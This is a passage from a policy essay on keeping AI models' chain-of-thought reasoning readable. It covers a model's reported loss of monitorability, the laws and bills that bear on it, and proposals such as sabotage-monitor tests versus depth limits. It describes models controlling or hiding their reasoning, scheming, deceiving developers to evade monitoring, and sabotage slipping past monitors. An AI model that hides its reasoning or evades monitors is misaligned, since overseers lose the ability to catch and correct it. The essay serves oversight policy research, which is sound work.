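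In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes had not set Astra's controllability apart. It was also "fairly confident" that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it during training. It found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, which had not happened with earlier models. Controllability also rose with no-CoT capability. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, who was then at OpenAI, attributed the wider loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

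The assurance about grading deserves some scrutiny because OpenAI had previously graded chains of thought by accident while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability. An outside reviewer concluded in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about those models. Still, the accidental grading shows that a developer can break its own training rule without noticing.

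Three days after the system card, Pachocki (2026) published a longer account, *An Alien Mind*. It calls CoT monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, and says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and some of the pressure from that supervision may reach the reasoning. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) makes models much smarter even without writing out their reasoning.

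None of these causes is architectural. The one about manipulation explains little, because it restates the rise in controllability that needs explaining. The other two explain more, and both would affect an ordinary transformer.

OpenAI published a more systematic study on 10 November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), whose authors include Pachocki and Korbak, examines four possible influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models. Because monitorability is harder to measure directly, the paper uses no-CoT capability and controllability as stand-ins, and calls both imperfect.

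The researchers found that better pretraining and "some architectural changes" raised no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise controllability. They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. From these results, they expected models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

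This fits the September statement about controllability, but it makes architecture one of the causes of the overall decline in readability. The system card rules out architecture only as a cause of the rise in controllability. Looping should mainly affect what a model can do without a chain of thought, and the November study finds that architecture can matter there. The two effects may also be connected, because a model that can work out the answer internally can use its chain of thought for whatever the user asks for, such as a description of a sunlit room. If that is part of why controllability and no-CoT capability rise together, extra depth could increase controllability indirectly.

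The explanation is convenient for OpenAI because it implies that a design choice many people had attacked was not to blame. But it is also very inconvenient, because a company can drop a design, whereas if monitorability falls because models are getting smarter, it falls with every improvement the company wants to make. That makes it a little easier to believe that OpenAI is sincere.

### The part that capability doesn't explain

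Some sceptics accept that capability matters but think the drop in readability at Astra was too large for capability alone to explain. Their best evidence concerns no-CoT capability, the ability to work without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that lower perplexity reliably goes with more of this ability. The post supports OpenAI on the main point, but it also argues that architectural changes such as Astra's reported looping can increase the ability further.

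To test whether Astra is unusual, we can draw a trend line through earlier models and see where Astra falls. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) puts Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above that line on one benchmark, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. These figures come from an AI-written digest of the post, which is a weak source for exact numbers. According to the digest, OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look normal. A point at the far end of a short line can pull the line towards itself, so a fair test has to leave Astra out.

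A gap of that size would be hard to explain by chance, but it doesn't show what the cause was. The standard deviation here measures how far earlier models fall from the line, so if they follow it very closely, even a modest difference in ability can be many standard deviations. The two Astra models presumably share much of their design and training, so they shouldn't count as independent cases. The gap would also reflect anything else new in Astra, such as new kinds of data, and any contamination of the benchmark.

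The reversal in the effect of reinforcement learning is also unexplained. This training raised controllability in Astra in a way it had not in earlier models, and OpenAI was still investigating why in September. The November finding about reinforcement learning and model-generated data narrows the possible causes. But greater capability wouldn't obviously lead us to expect a training stage to start having a new effect.

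The cleanest way to isolate the effect of looping is to train two models that differ only in whether they loop, as Geiping and colleagues did on a small scale. Running one looped model with fewer loops would take less compute and be nearly as informative. OpenAI could do both with its own models. Outsiders can only compare finished models that differ in many ways, and they don't have exact figures for the depth of either Astra or Sol.

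On present evidence, architecture probably contributed something to Astra's no-CoT capability and little directly to its controllability. Architecture's share of the total loss could be small or quite large, but the wider trend would probably exist without it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models and found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

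### What an architecture rule would have done

A law limiting every model to twice the depth of GPT-4 would have allowed Astra, if Pachocki's figure is right, and overseers would have lost just as much readability. A stricter law against running layers more than once would have ruled out Astra's reported design. But it would not have stopped the 11-fold rise in the odds of controlling a chain of thought between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which is known to reuse layers this way. It also would not stop better pretraining from shrinking the set of tasks that need written reasoning.

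The premise that only some architectures need to reason in text still holds, and the secret mathematics problems support it. But that need can also shrink within a single architecture, so an architecture rule would slow only one of several causes of the loss of readability. How long it would delay that loss depends on how much of Astra's extra no-CoT capability came from looping, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

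The case for a depth limit is stronger for the designs that Greenblatt feared would come next. A model that reasons for thousands of steps in internal numbers would not need text at all, whereas better pretraining reduces the need for text gradually, with each generation. Astra is too shallow to be evidence about such a model either way. A depth limit would not have prevented the losses of readability in 2026, but it could prevent the much larger loss that such a model would cause.

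## What do present and proposed AI laws require of readable reasoning?

No AI law enacted by the European Union, California or New York requires developers to keep a model's reasoning readable. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to its AI Act, comes closest, because developers who sign it agree to tell the regulator when a model's chain of thought becomes harder to read. American laws and bills rely mostly on general duties to assess catastrophic risk, which cover a loss of readability only if someone decides that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

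To compare the laws and bills below, suppose a large developer releases a model that runs its layers twice, giving it twice the opaque serial depth of its predecessor. A year later it releases another model that passes internal vectors from step to step and is a thousand times as deep. Both models are powerful enough that all of the laws and bills would cover them, and the developer has so far used CoT monitoring to catch misbehaviour. Would it have to report these changes, assess them, or stop?

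### The AI Act

The European Commission presented its 2021 proposal for the AI Act as technology-neutral, even though the proposal defined AI partly through an annex listing techniques such as machine learning and logic-based programming. The final Act dropped the annex and defines an AI system mainly by its function, which is to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

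The heaviest duties on model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of how the model arranges its computation.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer in the hypothetical would have to evaluate both models, but Article 55 doesn't specifically require it to check whether their reasoning is readable.

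The Act's documentation rules require developers to keep a technical file that covers the model's architecture and main design choices, with the reasons for them, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The developer would therefore have to record that it had started reusing layers, and why. This duty is technology-neutral, but the AI Office has to know to ask for the file, and the file needn't explain how the change affects oversight.

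Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, request safety measures, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It could in principle take these steps with the thousandfold model, but it would need grounds for thinking the model posed a systemic risk. Unreadable reasoning would be evidence of such a risk, but not proof.

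The Act's most explicit human oversight requirement covers systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively and interpret their output. A recruiter might be able to do both with a good explanation of each recommendation, regardless of how the underlying model reached it.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is so general that developers could reasonably disagree about what it requires. The EU published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to give them a way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but can show that it does in another way.

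The Code's Safety and Security chapter refers to chains of thought several times. Measure 5.1 commits developers to appropriate safety mitigations. Its examples include filtering out training data that might produce unwanted tendencies, such as unfaithful chains of thought, and using emerging techniques, including ways to make chain-of-thought reasoning transparent. Developers don't have to use either if they can justify different mitigations, so Measure 5.1 would not by itself rule out a model that reasons in vectors.

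The Code's reporting requirements are stricter. When a developer puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report with a high-level description of the architecture and of how the model differs from the developer's other models. Under Measure 7.5, the report must also cover developments that affect systemic risk more widely, including new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability, and information about whether safety mitigations still work. The Code's example of such information is a chain of thought that has become less legible to people. Constantin points out that the Code therefore requires developers to file with a regulator the reporting that Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2025.

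The developer would therefore have to report both changes, at least if the first one made the reasoning harder to read or made the model much better. But the Code doesn't require a figure for depth or a standard test of monitorability. The developer could truthfully describe the first model as a transformer that reuses some of its layers, and leave the AI Office to work out how much that matters. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra should describe the model's architecture and its less readable reasoning, but the full report is confidential, so outsiders can't use it to find out how deep Astra is.

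Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and loss of control is one of the risks they must always consider. They must justify this finding in the Model Report and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is probably where European law gives readable reasoning the most weight. If a developer had argued that its first model was safe because monitors could read its reasoning, it couldn't reuse that argument for a second model whose reasoning they couldn't read. It would have to find a new argument or hold the model back. But the developer writes the argument, so a company that planned to move to latent reasoning would have good reason not to rely heavily on CoT monitoring in its earlier filings.

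The Code also commits signatories to give some independent evaluators access to a model's chains of thought, if available. A developer whose model reasoned entirely in vectors could comply fully without giving evaluators any reasoning to read, because it would have no chains of thought to share.

### California, New York and Illinois

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that the most advanced models should be regulated through published safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a typical example. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

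Developers must also publish a report with every new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the kinds of output it produces, and large developers must also summarise their risk assessments. The required contents don't include the model's architecture. The developer in the hypothetical would have to publish two reports, but wouldn't have to mention in either that the model reasoned in a new way.

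The most relevant part of SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight mechanisms. That risk seems hard to assess seriously without asking whether overseers can read the model's reasoning, but the law lets the developer choose the method.

A framework can also make a voluntary safeguard binding. Under SB 53, a developer that had promised in its framework to monitor chains of thought would break the law if it quietly stopped. It could still amend the framework to drop the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore require the developer to disclose the change but wouldn't prevent it, and a developer that had never made the promise would have no change to disclose.

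Incident reporting is an unreliable backstop against the loss of readable reasoning, because it depends on that reasoning too. California requires developers to report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Switching to a model that reasons in vectors would not be an incident of this kind, because reasoning in vectors is not in itself deception. But the switch might lead the developer to recognise fewer incidents, because deception is harder to tell from an honest mistake without chains of thought like those the Hugging Face investigators relied on. The duty is technology-neutral, but it is much easier to fulfil with some architectures than with others.

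New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, but the act gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report most incidents. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of state laws groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two, so the developer would probably face similar duties there. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, also lists auditing among the requirements of leading state laws. An audit of whether a developer followed its framework would help keep reasoning readable only if the framework covered readability.

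### The bills in Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress at the start of December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison lists no provision on architecture or written reasoning in any of the bills.

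The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention architecture, chains of thought or latent reasoning in its definitions or in the required contents of a safety framework. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes nearly the same clause on deception as California's law. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, developers would have to publish a report whenever they deployed a new or substantially modified model.

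The largest developers would also need an assessment from an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. Supporters like this arrangement because it avoids writing today's methods into law. Fathom, which backs independent verification, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". In *What They're Saying*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that verifiers make the system "adaptive in a way static rules never could".

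The July text does address what happens when safeguards stop working. A verifier must explain how its methods will keep pace with technological change, and the regulator must revoke its licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. A verifier that relied on reading chains of thought would lose its licence, because the thousandfold model would make that method useless. The developer might then have to find another verifier with a better method, but it would not have to go back to a readable design. This would be a good result if a better method existed. If none did, the regulator would be under pressure to license a verifier with a weak one.

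The test verifiers apply is also loose. Mitigation is acceptable under the July text if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could concede that its new model was harder to monitor but argue that the model was useful enough to make up for it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would go further and require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. The developer would need approval to release either model. During approval, the regulator could ask about readability, but licensing would protect readable reasoning only if the regulator made it a condition of the licence.

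Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, to be the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office.

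SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to developing frontier models. A cap on depth fits neither category very well, because depth is a design feature and "inputs" more naturally means things like computing power and data. Since no-CoT capability is a capability, CAISI could perhaps limit how fast it grows from one model to the next. This would restrain deeper architectures without naming them, but unlike a cap on depth, it would also restrain better pretraining.

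The draft would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The provision could plausibly also support a monitorability standard, though that would stretch its meaning, since it is about how people supervise AI development.

Timing is the biggest problem for the hypothetical. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, but the two releases are only 12 months apart. A developer that released the first model on the day the bill became law could therefore release the second before those measures applied. Only the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

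An older Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to addressing readable reasoning. It would create a federal testing programme and let the government request detailed information about a model's architecture. The text on Congress.wiki also calls for a plan for future oversight that covers "scheming behaviors" found in testing, alongside risks such as self-replication. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and it is what overseers most hope to catch by reading a model's reasoning. The bill would have models tested for scheming, but it wouldn't protect any particular way of detecting it.

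### The two releases compared

The table shows how each text would apply to the hypothetical developer. For the FRONTIER Act, it combines the July text with the main features of the revised bill.

| Law or bill | Must it report the change? | Must it assess the model? | Must it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, to the AI Office, including less readable reasoning | Yes | If it finds the risk unacceptable, or the Commission intervenes |
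| California's SB 53, and probably the New York and Illinois laws | It must report the new model, but not the architecture | Yes, under its own framework | No |
| FRONTIER Act | It must report the new model, but no duty to describe the architecture stands out | Yes, with an independent verifier | If the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Only if the regulator asks | Yes, with an independent verifier | Until it has a licence |
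| SAFE AI Act | Only if evaluators or federal standards require it | Yes, with government evaluators | If the model fails federal standards or the Secretary blocks it |

No duty in these texts grows with depth, so the formal requirements are the same for a doubling as for a thousandfold increase. An assessor might still reasonably conclude that a model with doubled depth was only slightly harder to monitor than an ordinary new release. With a thousandfold increase, a competent assessor would notice that the developer had lost its main way of checking the model's intentions. But the assessor would have to know about the architecture, and only the European rules clearly guarantee that the regulator learns about it.

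The developer could also double the depth of a model it had already released by running more loops. The EU's Code deals with this fairly well, since it lists an increase in the computing power a model uses to produce answers as an example of a change that may require an updated Model Report. Under the July FRONTIER text, a significant change in how a developer deploys a model is a "substantial modification" if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Extra loops might qualify, depending on criteria that the regulator would write later. California lets each developer set out in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

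A developer might also use the thousandfold model for its own research without releasing it. A licence that applies only to release would not cover this, but SAFE would, because its evaluators would test models before internal use. In California, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but no official has to approve that use.

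### Who could add a rule on architecture

Several of these texts would let officials address readability without a new statute. The EU can revise its Code to make transparent reasoning a commitment rather than an example. The July FRONTIER text requires the regulator to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. The regulator could therefore require each framework to explain how the developer will oversee a model whose reasoning people can't read. SAFE's federal standards could include a monitorability test.

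Senate negotiators wanted a different approach, a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No text was public in September. Under such a duty, a court or regulator might ask whether a careful developer would have chosen an unreadable architecture when a readable one was available. The answer would probably depend on how much worse the readable model was. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported the same month on a separate bipartisan bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies.

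States could also act alone, unless Congress stops them. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act, contained a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The ban would clearly have applied to a state law against latent reasoning. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could also override the three existing state laws on frontier developers. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance for this reason. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so if one of them passed, a state could still limit depth or require readable reasoning. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan's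 description of it in September.

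## Can a rule that names no architecture secure readable reasoning?

Developers have their own reasons to keep their models' reasoning readable, since it helps them find out why a model failed and can warn them of misbehaviour. Anyone arguing for regulation has to explain why these reasons might not be enough, and the usual explanation is competition.

### The monitorability tax

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a coordination problem. All developers might benefit if everyone kept to architectures that people can monitor, but an individual developer might abandon them for fear of losing to its competitors. The right policy depends on how the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up to stay monitorable, compares with what society gains from monitorability.

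Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 10 a year while both of their models reason in text. A developer that switches to latent reasoning gets a cheaper model and takes 4 from a rival that hasn't switched. Each unreadable model also costs both developers 2, because accidents damage trust in the whole industry. With these made-up numbers, the yearly earnings are as follows, with A's first:

| | B stays readable | B switches |
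|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A switches | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

A and B each earn 2 more by switching, whatever the other does. If each looks only at this year's earnings, both switch and end up with 6 instead of the 10 they could have had. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same ordering of payoffs for two governments that each decide whether to pause an AI programme. It notes that the gain from cooperation, here 4, limits what each side will pay to check on the other.

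The outcome may be better if the developers can see each other's choices and care about later years. Switching alone earns 12 in the first year but only 6 in the second if the rival follows, for a total of 18, compared with 20 for staying readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests that publishing evidence about monitorability can create both this kind of incentive and reputational ones. However, this wouldn't deter a developer that expected to win the whole market in the first year.

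The problem also disappears if the advantage of switching is small. If switching took only 1 from the rival, that gain would not make up for the 2 lost in trust, and both developers would keep readable architectures without any law. Whether competition pushes developers away from readable architectures therefore depends on the size of the tax, which nobody knows.

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a blog post by one of the report's co-authors, gives a rough estimate from an informal survey of technical AI safety people. The median answer was that neuralese would make models ten times as efficient by the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, but answers varied hugely. The co-author doubts that coordination could survive an efficiency penalty above about threefold, and worries that a failed agreement could be dangerous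 too, because companies would rush to put large amounts of computing power into the newly allowed designs.

Wang and colleagues measured much smaller gains for their feedback design. But their model was small, and the survey was about a future one, so the two results don't really conflict.

The tax may also rise. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argues that neuralese is at a heavy disadvantage when most of the computing power goes into pretraining. An ordinary transformer can learn from every token of a document at once, whereas a model that depends on its own earlier internal states has to process the document in order or use an approximation. This disadvantage matters less in reinforcement learning, where every model has to produce its attempts step by step. Companies increased their spending on such later stages of training by orders of magnitude within a year.

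### Requiring the result

An outcome rule can treat all architectures alike and still give developers a reason to keep a readable one. In the example above, a yearly fine of more than 2 on any model that overseers can't monitor would remove the gain from switching, and the law wouldn't have to mention architecture. The argument against neutral rules is that they give developers no such reason, which is mostly true of a duty to report incidents.

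A large fine deters a developer only if the regulator is likely enough to prove its case. If the fine were 5 but the regulator could prove its case only 30% of the time, a developer would expect to pay 1.5 and would still switch. To prevent the switch, the regulator would have to succeed more than 40% of the time. So an outcome rule can work in principle, but only if someone can establish fairly reliably that a model is not monitorable.

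In mid-2026, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a rule that names no architecture. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it could not get serious sabotage past a monitor, even after testers had worked hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any technique the company used in practice, such as reading the chain of thought or using interpretability (the study of what a model's internal numbers mean). Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement by the companies or a transparency measure rather than a full ban.

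Hubinger thinks the most important safety argument in companies' risk reports is that their current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. This argument depends heavily on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. Supporters of latent reasoning reply that interpretability will let overseers monitor the new designs just as well. Hubinger answers that if they are right, they should be able to show it in a test. The test measures what a model could do if it tried, so a model wouldn't pass merely by being well-behaved.

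A company that failed could improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. In an earlier debate about pausing AI development, Hubinger similarly preferred a pause tied to safety conditions, partly because he thought governments were more likely to agree to clear, risk-based criteria.

The proposal has an advantage over a limit on depth, because it would force monitoring to keep up no matter why reasoning became less readable, even if the cause was better pretraining. It also covers models that a company uses only internally.

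### Disputes over a finished model

Another participant in the discussion thought the proposal reasonable and tentatively preferred it to no commitment, but argued that companies should also promise not to train neuralese models. The critic's main worry was that, under Hubinger's rule, the decisive test comes after a company has spent a great deal of money and effort on a model and many people there want to use it.

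The company might then argue that the tasks were unrealistic, that the testers had pushed the model harder than normal training ever would, or that its new interpretability tools had solved the problem. The critic expected such disputes to recur with every model and usually end with a decision to use it. Retraining a model with a different architecture is so expensive that a company might prefer a little extra training to "fix" its monitorability.

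The two-developer example shows how much timing matters. Suppose a training run costs 3. Before training, a developer gives up 2 by choosing the readable design. After training the unreadable one, it would give up 2 and pay 3 for another run, a total of 5. An expected fine of 4 would be enough to make the developer choose the readable design before training, but not to make it switch afterward.

A developer that expected to lose the dispute would choose the readable design from the start, so an outcome rule can still influence decisions made before training. But this depends on how strict the developer expects the test to be. If companies learn that they can usually get a model approved by arguing hard enough, the rule will have little influence before training, when the design is still easy to change.

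Architecture is much easier to judge early because opaque serial depth is known before training begins. Sheffield and colleagues contrast this with monitorability, since it is still unclear which tasks and methods should be used to measure it. Redwood Research adds that stopping work on a poorly monitorable architecture is cheaper for a company early in its research.

This objection is about when the test happens, and a neutral rule could require tests on prototypes before each large increase in scale, not just on the finished model. It could also give the decision to an outside evaluator with no stake in the model, although the company would still know far more than the evaluator. These changes would help if tests on small models revealed the problem in time.

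### What the tests can't cover

A sabotage test measures whether a monitor catches the kinds of sabotage the test's designers included. A readable chain of thought can also show an overseer problems that no test covers, such as a model misunderstanding its instructions or starting to treat its users as opponents. The critic therefore expected anyone who relied on tests alone to overestimate how safe a model was.

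Suppose a developer has two models, and its monitors catch 95% of test sabotage by each. One monitor reads the first model's chain of thought. The other reads the second model's internal numbers, using a tool trained on examples of the same sorts of sabotage. The first model probably gives overseers a better chance of noticing a new sort of misbehaviour, but an outcome rule that used only the catch rate would treat the two models as equal.

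A broader set of tests would reduce this gap. Researchers could hide an unusual flaw in a model and ask a separate team to find it without telling them what kind of flaw it was. Such exercises come closer to measuring general understanding, but it would be hard to set a pass mark for them because the results depend on the team's skill and the choice of flaws. The critic's point is strongest if readable text usually gives broad, accurate clues beyond what the tests measure. That seems likely for many current models, but nobody has measured how much the extra clues help.

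Hubinger's test also doesn't measure how likely a model is to attempt sabotage, only whether the attempt would succeed. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warn that models which reason extensively without text might drift further from human patterns of thought and become more likely to scheme. This might not matter much if the monitor were good enough, but if it catches 95% of attempts, it matters a lot whether a model makes one attempt or a thousand.

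### A change in the rate of growth

The critic argued that a new architecture might make unwritten reasoning improve faster from one generation of models to the next, without making a model noticeably harder to monitor at first. By the time tests showed the difference, a company might have built its software, training methods and research plans around the new design.

Ward and colleagues provide the best evidence on how fast models are already improving at reasoning without writing it out. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days. Earlier research found that it doubled every 182 days on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning.

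Now suppose a company can choose between two architectures that both start with a horizon of five minutes. With the old one, the horizon doubles every year, and with the new one it doubles every six months. After t years the horizon is 5 × 2^(t/d) minutes, where d is the doubling time in years:

| Time since the start | Old architecture | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
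| 6 months | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 year | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 18 months | 14 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 2 years | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |

After three months the difference is one minute, which a company could easily attribute to noise. After two years the new architecture can do four times as much without writing anything down. If an outcome rule set a limit of 60 minutes and the company tested a new model every six months, its models would pass at 10, 20 and 40 minutes and then fail at 80. By then the company would already depend on the new architecture.

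The measurements aren't precise enough to settle such a question quickly. Ward and colleagues had seven years of models, and their 95% confidence interval for the doubling time still runs from 167 to 691 days. Both rates in the example fall inside that interval. An evaluator with two or three models of a new design would have much less data.

The difference matters for safety because longer horizons allow more complicated hidden plans. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term plans to gain power. They estimate that if the trend continues, horizons will reach about 25 minutes by 2030, which would make much more subversion possible. They consider their figures a lower bound because models may do better with different prompts or training.

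There are two good replies to the growth argument. First, an evaluator might not have to wait two years. The company could train small models of several sizes with each architecture and see whether the gap between the architectures widens with scale. The results would not be conclusive, because a pattern in small models may not continue in large ones, but companies already rely on such experiments when they decide what to build.

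Nobody has also shown that a real architecture behaves this way. GPT-6 Astra's eightfold jump in unwritten reasoning was obvious in the first tests, whatever caused it. The growth argument describes a plausible way for an outcome rule to fail, which is a reason to test early and leave a wide safety margin.

Hubinger's side of the discussion argued on practical grounds that it is easier to persuade a company to drop a technique from its next model when clear evidence shows that the technique has made monitoring worse. Until then, its supporters can call the danger speculative, and they may be right. A company that had given up a promising architecture on theoretical grounds might also go back on that commitment as soon as a competitor seemed to be ahead.

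The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted it would arrive before the company trained the model or came to depend on the architecture. On this view, the best time to object is before anyone has invested heavily.

Which of them is right probably depends on the architecture. A model that passes internal vectors forward for thousands of steps might show a large effect in a modest prototype, which would give Hubinger's approach time to work. Repeating a few layers might have a small effect that grows over several generations, and waiting for evidence is most dangerous in this case. Unfortunately for supporters of an architecture rule, this kind of change is also the hardest to ban with a simple limit, because a looped model may be no deeper than an ordinary model with more layers.

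### How neutral wording can hide a change

Lawyers have had a similar argument about surveillance. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the law professor Paul Ohm argued against neutral drafting. The general worry is that a change in technology can transform a law's effects while its wording stays the same. Suppose a law lets the police record whom a suspect contacts, by any technology, without a full warrant. When people used landlines, this gave the police a list of telephone numbers. If the law also covered every online service a suspect contacted, it could reveal the suspect's illnesses, politics and daily routine. The legislature would not have voted on this expansion and might not notice it.

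Crootof and Ard explain in *Structuring Techlaw* that neutral laws often depend on assumptions from the time they were written. For example, an old property doctrine gave landowners the air above their land "up to the heavens". It named no technology, but it depended on the assumption that nobody could make practical use of the air. When aeroplanes arrived, American courts had to set the rule aside.

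A duty to monitor a model's written reasoning makes a similar assumption. Hubinger's rule names no such method, but it may still be vulnerable, because the required score could stay at 95% while companies switched from reading chains of thought to using tools that recognise only known kinds of sabotage. Officials would see the same result each year while overseers became gradually less able to notice anything unexpected.

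Crootof and Ard also describe how a neutral rule leaves less of the decision with the lawmaker than a specific one does, and more with whoever applies the rule later, which may be the company itself. Their example is "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, a phrase that may help states agree because they understand it so differently. "Adequate monitorability" could easily win support from safety researchers and AI companies for the same reason. Their disagreement would then reappear when someone had to decide whether a particular model passed.

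Specific laws are not generally more durable than neutral ones. In *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, Cooper (2026) argues that American communications privacy law needs technology-neutral rules because forty years of technological change have exposed gaps and inconsistencies in the 1986 statute. But Greenberg points out in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* that American copyright law has used neutral default rules for four decades, yet Congress has revised it many times and it still treats equivalent technologies inconsistently.

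When a technology-specific law fails, it often leaves an obvious gap, which may prompt the legislature to act. A technology-neutral law can fail while everyone still complies with it. This seems more worrying for readable reasoning, because overseers would lose some of the information they needed to notice the failure.

### A mandate in effect

An outcome rule can sometimes have the same effect as an architecture rule. Suppose the law requires a monitor to catch nearly all serious sabotage, and only models that reason in text can meet this standard. Developers then have to build models that reason in text, even though the law names no architecture.

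Under a rule that names no architecture, developers could switch to another architecture as soon as interpretability improved enough for it to pass, without waiting for the legislature to repeal anything. A written mandate would continue to protect readable reasoning until someone changed the law, whether or not anyone still needed it.

So the argument against neutral rules concludes too much. A neutral rule can secure readable reasoning for as long as nothing else achieves the required result. It can't secure readable reasoning for its own sake, but most people in this dispute want readable reasoning because it helps them oversee AI, and they would replace it with something better.

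Such a rule could also become stricter than a ban on neuralese. If models became so capable that neither their written reasoning nor their internal numbers revealed enough, no architecture would pass, and companies would have to hold back their most capable models until monitoring improved. Some supporters would regard this as the rule's main benefit, but whoever set the standard would face strong pressure to lower it.

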